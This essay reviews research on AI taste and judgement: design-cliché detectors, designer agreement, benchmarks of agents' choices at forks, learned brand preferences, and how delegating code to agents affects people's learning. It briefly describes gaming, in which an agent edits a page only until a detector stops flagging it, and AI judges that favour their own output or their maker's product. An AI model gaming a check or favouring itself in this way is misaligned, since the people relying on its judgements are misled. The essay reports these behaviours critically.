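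In design, the tasteful alternative to the AI look has become a cliché too. Impeccable's website describes the AI look of 2022 as purple gradients, glass effects and neon glows, and that of 2026 as "Fraunces, warm cream, editorial restraint" (Fraunces is a typeface). Impeccable's *Changelog* (2026) reports that 74% of pages made by GPT-5.5 in its tests had a cream or beige background.

According to the changelog, lines in the skill itself caused some of these defects. That can't be the whole explanation, because the tests were run with the skill switched off, according to the same entry. There is a clearer case of the tool causing sameness. Impeccable used to suggest a few bold styles, including one based on computer terminals and one on industrial signs, to help users break away from an existing look, but the model kept converging on the same three directions. Impeccable now has the model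 start from the brand's personality instead.

Lists of rules can be updated. Impeccable added 14 rules on 28 May 2026, including one against cream backgrounds, and the skill checks for a new version once a day. Impeccable also dropped a rule against centring everything, because too many good pages are centred. Updates can keep a list useful as long as someone keeps noticing new habits soon after they appear. Everyone who uses the list depends on that person's taste.

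Updating the list can also discourage good design choices. The current list discourages purple gradients, cream backgrounds, dark pages with glowing accents, several popular typefaces and the use of a single typeface. Each rule made sense when somebody added it, but a bakery may have a good reason to use cream. And if a designer has to avoid every recent fashion, the models' output still determines what her page looks like.

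Other methods try to widen a model's choices without a list of bans. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking for several answers with their probabilities increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Asking for originality is less reliable. In the experiment with names, an instruction to avoid clichés made repetition slightly worse in 13 of 20 models. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with metaphors. Their strongest prompts cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas.

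It may be better to bring in something from outside the model. *InfiniteWeb* gives its model screenshots of real websites to work from. Impeccable now starts new projects from one of 129 colours that its makers picked by hand. Shin and colleagues propose that the tool ask questions before it makes anything. Somebody who wants a site for a café in São Paulo would first choose among moods that reflect the city, instead of getting the muted, minimalist design that models produce by default. They call this "productive friction" but did not test it.

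The clinic's link to other days also came from outside the model, from the manager's knowledge of her patients. A list of forbidden colours would not have led an agent to add that link.

### A warning or a gate

The same detector can assist a person's judgement or replace it. In a browser, Impeccable outlines each suspicious element and names the rule it breaks. The user can switch off any rule or record that she meant to break it. Impeccable can also send its results to a team's automatic release checks. If the team decides that any flag blocks the release, nobody looks at the page to judge whether a flagged choice, such as a cream background, was a good one.

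False alarms do more harm at a gate than in a warning. In the example where one page in twenty is AI-designed, a warning would make 95 people glance at a page and move on, whereas a gate would block 95 pages that people had designed themselves. A missed fault is also harder to notice at a gate, because people trust a pass. Impeccable used to offer a fast mode that ran only about ten of its 41 fixed rules. According to the changelog, a page could come out "clean" because most of the rules had never run. Impeccable now ignores that setting and always runs the full scan.

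An agent loop can go further than a gate by having the agent change the page until the detector finds nothing. The detector's list then becomes the agent's definition of good design. For example, the agent can satisfy a rule against cream by choosing pale grey, which may suit the project no better.

A gate makes more sense for some of the "Quality" rules. The contrast between text and background is easy to calculate, the usual minimum for body text is 4.5 to 1, and an agent that raises the contrast to pass the check also makes the text easier to read. Replacing one fashionable typeface with another only satisfies the detector. Neither Krebs nor Impeccable reports whether visitors behave differently on pages without the signs of AI, so there is little reason yet to block a release over those signs.

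Suppose the clinic's manager runs the detector and gets two warnings, that the link to other days is too pale and that the whole page uses one typeface. She has the link darkened because some patients have poor eyesight and need it to find a day that suits them. She keeps the single typeface because a short form hardly needs two.

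## Whether AI models can learn the judgement

A model can learn taste only from examples that mark one option as better. The marking can come from results, such as a year of booking records, or from opinions, such as the votes of a panel of designers. A model that learns from results can be right even when every expert disagrees with it. If it learns from opinions, it can at best predict what those people would say, so it matters how far they agree with one another.

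### How far designers agree

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, had 20 designers make 12,000 comparisons between AI-made phone screens, with everyone judging the same pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

As with Cohen's kappa, an α of 1 means perfect agreement, and about 0 means agreement no better than guessing. Two designers picked different screens in 37.6% of pairs. Chance would give about 50%, so α was 1 − 0.376/0.5, or 0.25.

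Some of this disagreement may come from inexperience. *DesignPref* describes the raters as professionals with at least a year of experience. But in the later paper on personalised screens, which has identical statistics, Peng and colleagues describe them as ranging from students who had taken an introductory course to people whose jobs involved design. Agreement also depended on the kind of screen. It was highest for forms, at 72%, and only 54% to 57% for login, camera and media player screens. The booking page is a form, so the clinic's manager could expect designers to agree about it more than usual.

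*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) found even less agreement among more experienced designers. Ten professionals with four to ten years of experience, in two groups of five, compared posters, logos and other graphics from four image models. They used nine criteria, with a separate set of 80 requests for each. Two designers in the same group preferred the same image in about 58% of pairs. They agreed most on whether an image contained the right text (61%) and least on whether its colours went well together (55%). Zhu and colleagues ran the same calculation on people's rankings of sushi and got 57%.

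### One taste or several

Designers may disagree because they apply a shared standard unreliably or because they have different standards. If they share a standard, pooling their votes cancels out many of the mistakes, and one model can serve everybody. If they don't, the pooled votes may describe a taste that nobody has.

The overall level of agreement isn't enough to settle this. Suppose all 20 designers had the same standard and each applied it correctly 75% of the time, making mistakes independently. Two of them would then agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), almost exactly the rate Peng and colleagues found.

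Zhu and colleagues looked for rival camps by checking whether the designers' majority votes ran in a circle, as the votes of the clinic's doctors, receptionist and patients did. Random rankings would produce a circle for about 21% of requests. The actual rate was 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion, so the researchers concluded that designers share a weak common order and that a single model should work best. However, their test can miss two camps with opposite tastes, because the larger camp would win every vote and the results would never run in a circle.

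There is better evidence that personal differences exist. Thirteen of the 20 people in *DesignPref* went back to the 106 pairs of screens that had divided opinion most evenly and explained their choices. Some preferred dark screens and others light ones, and some wanted a few clear options while others wanted everything on one page. Peng and colleagues repeatedly split the screens into two random halves. People who stressed readability over visual polish in one half nearly always did so in the other, with a typical correlation of 0.92. The typical correlation for simplicity versus completeness was 0.84. Random mistakes would not produce this consistency, although the correlations describe people's explanations and not their choices.

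If tastes differ, a model trained on one person's choices should predict that person better than a model trained on everyone's. *DesignPref* tested this with UIClip, a model built to rate screens, and with GPT-5:

| Model | Examples it received | Correct predictions of one designer's choices |
|---|---|---|
| UIClip | None from these designers | 55.1% |
| UIClip | 7,200 choices by all 20 designers | 57.5% |
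| UIClip | 360 choices by the designer in question | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | None | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | Eight choices by the designer in question | 58.9% |

The personal models performed slightly better with a twentieth of the data. They were still slightly worse at predicting a designer's judgements than another designer in the group would have been, since two designers agreed 62% of the time.

The later paper made better use of other people's choices, which left less for personal data to add. Its system predicted a new person's choices with 61.1% accuracy before that person had made any, and 62.05% after eight. In the experiment, 12 users preferred the screens that this system picked for them, but none of the rival methods used other people's choices without the personal ones. The system may therefore have done better mostly by predicting what people in general like.

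Research ideas show a similar mixture of shared and personal taste. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had two PhD researchers and three AI models each rate 2,000 AI-written research ideas, and trained a separate model on each set of ratings. The table shows how often each trained model put two ideas in the order that a researcher preferred:

| Ratings used for training | First researcher | Second researcher |
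|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own | 77% | 80% |
| The other researcher's | 75% | 75% |
| An AI model's | 54% to 67% | 46% to 62% |

We can't conclude much about researchers in general from only two people. But these two had far more in common with each other than with the AI raters, which suggests that it is risky to train a model of human taste on another model's ratings to save money.

### How well models judge design

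Zhu and colleagues tested how often nine existing models chose the same image as the majority of the panel. The best model did so 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small model they trained on the designers' choices reached 61%. They estimated that a single designer would agree with the majority 74% of the time.

That last number makes the gap look larger than it is, because it counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. Five people choosing at random would score 69% on the same measure. The paper reports that all five designers agreed on 17.3% of pairs, four on 36.1% and three on 46.6%. These splits imply that a designer agrees with the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, counting a tie as half, so the small model predicts the panel roughly as well as a fellow designer would.

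But the model doesn't judge like a designer. When all five designers preferred the same image, it chose that image only 65% of the time. The researchers also used the same data to pick the best of several versions and to report its score, which tends to inflate that score.

The nine existing models are a poor guide to today's best systems because they were older scoring programs and fairly small open models. Some of their choices hardly depended on the content. One model chose the image on the same side in 87% of pairs, even after the researchers swapped the two. When a model chose the same image before and after a swap, it agreed with the panel 55% to 66% of the time. Asking twice therefore helps with models, as it can when the manager checks her own choices, but it leaves many pairs without an answer.

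### What a better judge is worth

A few points of accuracy can matter more than they seem to. Suppose two options differ in value by *d*, and a judge picks the better one with probability *p*. A coin toss would pick it half the time, so the judge's average gain over a coin toss is:

gain = *pd* − 0.5*d* = (*p* − 0.5)*d*

If the better of two booking pages would save the clinic 40 abandoned bookings a month, then *d* is 40:

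| Chance of picking the better page | Abandoned bookings saved per month, compared with a coin toss |
|---|---|
| 54% | 1.6 |
| 61% | 4.4 |
| 74% | 9.6 |
| 100% | 20 |

Raising accuracy from 54% to 61% nearly triples the gain. The manager can use the same formula to decide whether to let a tool choose. If she would be right 65% of the time and the tool 61%, letting it choose loses 0.04 × 40, or 1.6 bookings a month, which may be worth less than the time she saves.

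A judge's usefulness also depends on which choices it gets right. Suppose half the clinic's choices involve a difference of 10 bookings and half a difference of 70. A judge that guesses on the small ones and is right 72% of the time on the large ones has an accuracy of 61% and gains 7.7 bookings per choice over guessing every time. A judge that is right 72% of the time on the small ones and guesses on the large ones has the same accuracy but gains only 1.1. If designers tend to be unanimous when the difference is large, Zhu's model is therefore less useful than its average accuracy suggests.

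All of this assumes that *p* is the chance of picking the page that works better for patients. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with designers, which is something else. Suppose the panel picks the better page with probability *q*, the model agrees with the panel with probability *a*, and the model's departures from the panel have nothing to do with which page is better. Then:

*p* = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

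With *q* at 70% and *a* at 61%, *p* is only 54.4%, and the clinic gains 1.8 bookings a month instead of 4.4. If the panel predicts results no better than chance, like the A/B-test practitioners in Dooskin's study, the clinic gains nothing even from a perfect copy of the panel.

### Learning from how the work turned out

Coding agents leave records of what they tried and whether it succeeded, which researchers can use to grade a model's judgement without relying on anyone's opinion. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such records to build Taste-Bench, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two directions before seeing the results, an ability they call taste. In most of the questions, one direction ran into a failure, so the test measures how well a model predicts what will work more than how well it ranks options that all work.

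The questions come from forks in agents' past work. In some, two attempts at the same task started the same way and then diverged, and only one succeeded. In others, a single agent chose one direction, failed and recovered by taking another. The model being tested receives the task, the work up to the fork and a neutral description of both directions.

One fork comes from Ansible, a program for managing computers. An agent had to make Ansible's documentation command show a placeholder when information was missing. It could add the placeholder where the command assembles its output, or change the shared helper functions that supply the information. The agent changed the helpers, broke three existing tests that relied on their old output, and then moved the placeholder. A programmer who asks what else depends on a shared function might well have predicted this. Other forks have less to do with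 good design. In one, the right answer depended on a hidden test that rejected two extra fields in the data.

Pan and colleagues began with about 3,800 agent runs on software and AI research tasks, in which a model found 4,657 possible forks. Four other models then checked the questions. The researchers dropped a question if all four could answer it from the wording of the options alone, or if any of them disagreed with the supposed answer after seeing the full record. This left 502 questions, 390 of them about software.

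Each model answered every question twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time, and a question counted as correct only if both answers were right. Two independent guesses would both be right 25% of the time. The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5%. The paper appeared in September 2026, and newer models may do better.

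The 59.7% score is hard to judge. A model that chose at random but kept its choice when the order changed would score 50%, so 25% is a low baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in both orders on 448 questions and was right on 292 of those, or 65%. But the questions are unusually hard. The researchers removed the obvious ones, and in about two thirds of the rest, a capable agent had first made the wrong choice. Similar models would tend to make the same mistakes, and their error rate in ordinary work should be lower.

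The most informative result concerns when the deciding evidence appears:

| When the evidence for the better direction appears | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already visible before the choice | 158 | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| Only as hints, which together are enough | 219 | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| In the first result after the choice | 56 | 44.6% | 31.5% |
| After further work | 69 | 21.7% | 21.0% |

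A model sorted the questions into these groups after learning the answers, so hindsight may have made some choices look easier to foresee than they were. In the last row, every model that answers consistently does worse than guessing. On those questions, the better models probably picked the losing direction both times, presumably because it looked more promising.

More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.2% over all the questions at its lowest reasoning setting and 56.0% at its highest, and a smaller model, Luna, gained about two points, which could be chance. Both models reasoned longest about the questions they most often got wrong. If the deciding evidence doesn't exist yet, more reasoning won't find it, and a team would do better to try both directions for an hour. The clinic's manager did something similar when she had three pages made and then watched patients use one.

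People might find these choices just as hard. Two reviewers answered 100 of the questions, including 30 that the filters had removed, before and after seeing how the work turned out. Afterwards, they agreed with the recorded answer in 170 of the 172 judgements in which they preferred one direction, which is good evidence that the answers are right. But the appendix on this review doesn't include their first choices, which would have shown whether the best model is better or worse than an experienced programmer.

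### Training the judgement

Pan and colleagues also tried to teach this judgement to Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model. They told one copy of the model which direction had succeeded and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained another copy, which wasn't given the answer, to reason the same way. On software tasks it hadn't been trained on, the model's score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, about level with Claude Opus 5 on the same questions.

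All 11 projects supplied both training and test questions, so the model was tested on new tasks from projects it had already seen. It may have learned how those particular projects and their tests behave. That would still be useful, but it is closer to Goedecke's familiarity with a codebase than to taste that carries over to any project.

The researchers then checked whether better judgement helps an agent finish its work. An untrained copy of the same model attempted 41 software tasks:

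| Advice given to the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| The trained model's choice at each fork | 33.7% |
| The successful direction at each fork | 39.0% |

This gain probably overstates what better taste would add to a new project. The forks came from earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks, so the agent learned in advance where those attempts had gone wrong and which approaches were worth considering. It was also told to run the tests before submitting, which could have helped by itself. Pan and colleagues didn't try random advice or advice from the untrained model, and either comparison would show how much of the gain came from good choices. The untrained model picks the better direction at 53% of software forks, compared with 74% for the trained one.

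Even so, the method gives reason to doubt that taste will stay scarce, because no person labelled the training questions and agents produce more forks every day. *Taste Is Not a Moat* predicted that models would learn taste from what people click on and imitate. With this method, they can also learn it from their own failures.

### Judging research before the results

Citation counts give scientific papers a rough score after publication. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and year would receive more citations, using only their titles and abstracts. The best trained model chose the correct paper in both presentation orders for 82.7% of pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 81.6% without special training. The trained model did equally well on papers published after its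 training data ended.

Citations measure attention, which depends on fashion as well as quality, and the researchers used only pairs in which one paper had clearly more citations. Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose ideas that such a judge would favour. Three other AI models picked its ideas over those of the same model before this training about four times in five. No person rated the ideas or carried them out, and the two researchers in Gu's experiment give reason to doubt that AI raters can replace human ones.

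Proposing a good idea seems to be harder for models than recognising a popular one. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. They used the similarity of the human papers to one another as the benchmark. The proposals reached 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. Agents often found the problems that people went on to study but seldom arrived at the same concrete approach.

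Zhong and colleagues tested whether proposals that match no human paper might be opportunities that everyone missed. Experts rated proposals and papers without knowing which was which, and they rated the unmatched proposals lowest. Some of the six models used were small or old, including one from April 2025, so larger or newer models might do better.

Zhong and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study called TASTE, which is unrelated to the design dataset of the same name. Models had to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and they did worse than experts. The study scored their choices against expert ratings rather than the outcome of the research, so a model with better judgement than the experts would have lost marks for disagreeing with them.

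Some choices have no later score. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models the goals and findings of recent papers and asked which of two directions to pursue next. For each paper, one was the direction its authors had recommended, and the other was a plausible one from a similar paper. The models saw each pair in both orders and chose the recommended direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs. Ten people who tried some of the questions chose it 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so the figures aren't comparable.

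Trehan and Chopra sensibly avoid calling the other answers wrong, since nobody will pursue both directions and compare them. They can show, however, that the models have stable preferences of their own. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models chose the other direction both times, often one that extended the work to a larger scale or a more general setting. If many laboratories followed such advice, more of them might work on the same things, even if each choice was reasonable.

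### Preferences that models pick up in training

Models may acquire such preferences without anyone intending it. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The most common answer was Nike when Parikh asked for the name of a running shoe brand, but Brooks when Parikh asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick. The most common pick differed from the most common name in 26 of the 42 categories, and models from different companies moved to the same alternatives, such as Firefox instead of Chrome.

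Parikh traced the change through three open models whose makers had released a copy after each stage of training. Learning from example answers barely changed which brand a model picked from a short list. Preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers is better, made the models 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to pick the new favourite. Yet these brands hardly appeared in the training data. The preferred answer named the new favourite in only three of 260,000 pairs of answers for one family of models.

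Parikh suspects that the taste comes from the AI judges that decide which answers count as better. In the one case with a single judge, GPT-4o, preference training moved the model's picks about 8 points towards GPT-4o's own favourites (uncertainty range 2 to 14). The evidence is thin, because all three models came from one laboratory and Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that had done the judging. The study also doesn't show whether Brooks is a better recommendation than Nike, which would depend on the runner.

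AI judges may also rate their own work too highly, as Osmani found with his agent loops, and shared preferences make this harder to correct. Parikh found a similar bias towards a model's own maker. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. Suppose a judge picks its own page 70% of the time when a person's page is better. Then *p* is 0.3 and the gain is −0.2*d*, so tossing a coin would give better results. Self-preference could also inflate a software factory's satisfaction score if the same model wrote and judged the software. Using another company's model as the judge might remove the bias towards one maker, but if models from different companies have learned similar tastes, the judge will still tend to favour the first model's work.

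The clinic's manager could therefore ask five models which page to publish, get the same answer from all of them, and have little more evidence than if she had asked one. Her own booking records would be better evidence, but she has too few patients to train a model on them. A company that runs booking pages for thousands of clinics could record which pages patients abandon and train a model on those records. The model might predict abandoned bookings better than any designer, but each clinic would still have to decide how many extra phone calls to reception it would accept in exchange for fewer abandoned bookings.

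## Whether people keep their judgement when agents do the work

Even a company that trains a model on its booking records needs people who can decide what the model should aim for and notice when it goes wrong. Many programmers say they learned to judge software by writing it, and agents now do much of the writing. The worry that follows is easier to test as an argument with four premises:

1. People acquire good judgement about software mainly by making it.
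2. When an agent makes it for them, they learn less.
3. Choosing, reviewing and criticising the agent's work doesn't make up for the loss.
4. Tools that replace judgement still need people with good judgement, to write specifications and check the AI judges.

If all four are true, software factories are using up the judgement people already have and doing nothing to help them develop more. Assisting tools could help people develop it only if choosing among an agent's versions teaches them what they used to learn by making software themselves.

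### Learning by doing the work

In *Earning taste and judgment*, Osmani (2026) writes that almost all his taste came from writing routine code, fixing bugs and solving small problems thousands of times, and none of it from talent. "Taste used to be a byproduct of the reps," he writes, but agents now do this work. He concludes that junior programmers have to acquire taste on purpose.

Alasdair Allan describes the same loss in *The Ladder Is Missing Rungs*, the summary of a conference talk. He explains that junior tasks used to teach the fundamentals and mid-level work built judgement. Juniors can now release mid-level work, but they can't debug at that level. InfoQ's *How Artificial Intelligence Disrupts Engineering Progression* (2026) quotes him as saying that 80% to 90% of engineering questions now go to AI instead of colleagues, so beginners miss what they would have learned struggling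 through a problem with a mentor. That may overstate the loss. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 of 13 accounts by junior developers describe no longer asking seniors about syntax or which library to use. They still ask about business rules, project conventions and architecture, which involve judgement.

Osmani and Allan are experienced engineers looking back, and neither can know which of those thousands of repetitions taught him anything. Practice doesn't always produce judgement, as Dooskin's A/B-test practitioners showed.

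The first premise is also more plausible for engineering judgement than for product taste. The clinic's manager has never written code, and she judges booking pages by what she knows about her patients. But a version of the problem affects the clinic too. The receptionist knows why patients phone because she answers the calls. If the booking page works well, many of those calls will stop, and in a few years she may know less about what patients need.

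### What people learn while AI writes the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment for Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half worked without AI, and half had an assistant in a side panel, running on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on concepts, code reading and debugging, without AI.

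The AI group scored about 50% and the other group about 65%, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27. In its summary, Anthropic gives the second score as 67% and describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging, perhaps because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

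Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
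| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, at least as high as the group without AI, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged 33%. So the whole loss came from people who delegated the writing or the debugging. But participants chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able programmers, who might have scored well anyway. Assigning some people to ask for explanations and others to delegate would settle whether the way they used the AI caused the difference.

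The assistant was also a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expected an agent to do more harm because people have to think less about what to ask it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their code, and the other used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The agent group built a more accurate game in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did little better than the chatbot group, despite starting from better code.

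This experiment also gives some evidence on whether reviewing code can replace writing it. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time got 78% of the questions right, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. But the seven had known more to begin with, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. The students realised that they understood less with the agent, but most still preferred it.

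In both experiments the quiz came straight after the work. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, repeated their quiz two days later. Their 55 students wrote better code with ChatGPT than with a web search (89% against 69%) but remembered less about it (41% against 53%), and the gap was just as large in the second quiz. *It's Complicated* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment that found no significant difference in what 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 had learned, either immediately or a week later.

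So people who delegate code usually know less about it afterwards. These quizzes don't show whether people also lose taste, because nobody taking them had to pick the better of two working designs.

### Longer studies

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why there is so little long-term evidence. Experiments can measure whether people gain a skill, but only in small groups. Companies' usage records cover far more people but show only what they did with AI, not what they learned.

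Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, partly avoids this problem by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Ordinary users with stronger signs improved slightly less, losing about 6% of the average gain in rating. Users who had reached elite contests that ban AI showed no clear loss. In one of those contests, recent entrants whose practice had shifted further towards these signs were, if anything, on higher-scoring teams. Yao argues that the qualifying rounds exclude people who have AI do their practice for them but let through those who practise with it. However, people who got better at programming without AI would also solve more problems at the first attempt, which could explain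 the contest results.

Experiments in law also give mixed results. David Autor and colleagues gave some of 133 patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months and then took it away. According to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), the senior lawyers who had used it kept an advantage of 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers who had used it had no average gain, but Yao notes that their work was more often either poor or good than that of juniors who had never had it. Some may have learned from the tool while others relied on it to do the work.

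Midwest Frontier AI describes a trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota. One group used AI to summarise legal sources and then had to apply the law without it. They did better than students who had written the summary unaided, according to the abstract that Centennial Man (2026) reproduces. Much like the programmers who asked Trio questions, they used AI to understand the material before reasoning about it themselves. When all the students later revised their work with AI, the weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse.

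People can also lose a skill they already have. Yao cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI. None of these studies tested people's unaided judgement after they had worked with a current coding agent for months.

### Students who gave up their judgement and took it back

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria through a semester-long team project. The course encouraged them to use AI. The researchers surveyed them three times and held group interviews with eight of the sixteen teams.

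Many students didn't know the tools the project required, and the first deadlines were tight. They had AI set up the project, which meant it also made some of the main design decisions, although the students insisted they had made those themselves. Later they were stuck with bugs in code they couldn't follow. When the interviewer asked what they did with output they couldn't check, one said "I would try to keep going" and another said "Cross your fingers". Some tried a second AI model instead of working out the problem. Several described feeling ashamed, or said the project didn't feel like theirs.

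Students who kept their judgement said it rested on knowing the technology. One had used the same tools in a work placement, and another gave AI only tasks he or she could have done alone. One team let AI write everything until the project "failed spectacularly", and then all its members spent three hours watching tutorials on the framework they were using. Only then could they see where the AI's code was wrong. (This is encouraging, because three hours is much less than Osmani's thousands of repetitions, though these students could already program.)

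They also described habits that helped them keep control:

- starting a new chat when the AI went off track, and keeping each chat to one problem
- writing standing instructions for the AI
- asking for a plan and editing it before the AI wrote any code
- having it work in steps small enough to test
- asking it to explain the code it had written

Interviews can show how giving up judgement felt and what people think helped, but not how common it was or whether the students who said they understood their code really did. They also can't show that the habits worked, because the course relaxed its deadlines and taught a class on using AI at about the time many students changed how they worked. No comparable group did the project without AI, and a large, open-ended project might have overwhelmed beginners anyway. The surveys' tick-box questions, however, missed the problem almost completely. Nearly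 all the students reported that AI saved time or helped them reach their goals, so a company that relies on satisfaction surveys could also miss the problem.

### Fewer first jobs

Judgement may also become rarer because fewer people get the chance to start a career in tech. Osmani collects several figures on this. Postings for junior and standard tech jobs on the recruitment site Indeed fell by 34% from early 2020, against 19% for senior and manager jobs. The share of tech adverts asking for at least five years' experience rose from 37% to 42%. In March 2026, 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed, a higher rate than among workers in general.

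AI can't explain all of this. The Indeed figures start almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, and Osmani thinks companies are partly correcting for earlier overhiring. The number of computer science graduates also kept growing. The best evidence of an AI effect comes from economists at Stanford, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, up to October 2025. Because this figure is relative, it leaves out changes that affect everyone equally, but Osmani reports that the data only became clear enough to isolate AI's effect after 2024.

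Participants at a private Thoughtworks retreat took the opposite view, concluding that juniors are more profitable than ever because AI makes them useful sooner (quoted in Willison, 2026). They worried more about mid-level engineers who were hired during the boom and may never have learned the fundamentals.

If junior hiring keeps falling, no single company has much reason to stop it. A company that trains a junior has to deal with her mistakes, and a competitor can hire her once she has good judgement. Allan proposes something like a medical residency, in which juniors rotate through routine work because it teaches them, but this has the same problem.

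### Exercises for training judgement

Programmers and teachers have proposed several ways to get the practice back:

- **Predict before looking.** Before opening the agent's versions, the person writes down what a good one would do and which approach will work best. She then compares this with what the agent made, and again with the results.
- **Explain the failures.** She has an agent make ten to twenty versions of one thing, such as a headline or a form, and writes a sentence on why each one fails. She may reject them all.
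- **Review with a senior.** The junior decides whether to accept a change and explains why. The senior then gives her own verdict, and they discuss any difference.
- **Keep some tasks by hand.** Osmani suggests building something substantial without an agent, and taking one system all the way to failure.
- **Keep a record.** Osmani also suggests writing one sentence about every mistake an agent makes and looking for patterns after thirty days. Another of his exercises is to write a rubric for good code and try it on fifty pull requests written by agents.

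Working by hand has the best support, because the programmers who learned more in Shen and Tamkin's experiment worked that way. But the experiment doesn't show how much work by hand is enough, or whether it helps with taste.

*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes a first programming course that allowed AI and reviewed students' code by interviewing them about it. In that course, 58 of 94 students said the interviews helped them learn, and 65% agreed that the interviews helped them avoid relying too much on AI, though these figures reflect students' opinions rather than test scores.

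The evidence for predicting first is indirect. Bergh and Vassar cite research showing that people often remember more when they produce an answer themselves, and answering first can reduce over-reliance on an AI's advice. Neither finding shows that a person's next prediction will be better. The exercise of explaining failures most resembles Dow's experiment with parallel drafts, but his participants made their own drafts. Someone with poor taste can also write twenty convincing reasons that are all wrong, and needs results, or at least a better judge, to correct them. Osmani offers no test of his record-keeping exercises.

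Changing the tool may work better than relying on people's discipline. Yao describes an experiment in high-school maths in which ordinary access to ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades in a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, but without lowering exam grades. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes a similar tool for programmers, an agent that explains what it is doing through a separate channel so that it doesn't interrupt the work. Tools like these could make the third premise false, though a programmer in a hurry can ignore the explanations.

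### Could people learn faster with agents?

Earlier tools also took over routine work without ruining their users' skills. *Engineers aren't afraid of AI* recalls the dispute over calculators in schools. Later research found that students who used them got better at problem-solving and understood concepts better, and mostly kept their arithmetic, although some younger pupils lost ground. Yao cites a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. But a chess computer replaces the opponent, so players still have to find their own moves, whereas an agent that writes the whole program takes over the programmer's own work.

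Agents can also give people experience they would not otherwise get. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 37% described doing work they could not do before. Many said they had learned new skills, though nobody tested whether they had. Unmitigated Risk (2025) suggests having a model invent realistic outages and messy data migrations for beginners to practise on, which would replace some of Allan's 3 a.m. failures.

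The most promising version of this argument is that agents let people make more attempts and so get more feedback. How much this helps depends on how long the feedback takes. If a designer spends two weeks building a page and then waits six weeks for enough bookings to judge it, she learns from six or seven pages a year. If an agent builds each page in a day, she learns from about eight. A programmer speeding up a program can measure the result within an hour, so cutting the work from two weeks to a day gives him about nine times as many attempts. People who use agents should therefore develop engineering judgement much faster than taste in products, unless their company has enough users to test many versions at once.

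The fourth premise may not stay true, since models are getting better at the judgement that factories still need from people. If they become good enough, a company could let its employees' judgement fade without making worse software. But it would need to know that the models were that good, and if it relied on its own staff to check, they would have to do so while their own judgement was still good enough.
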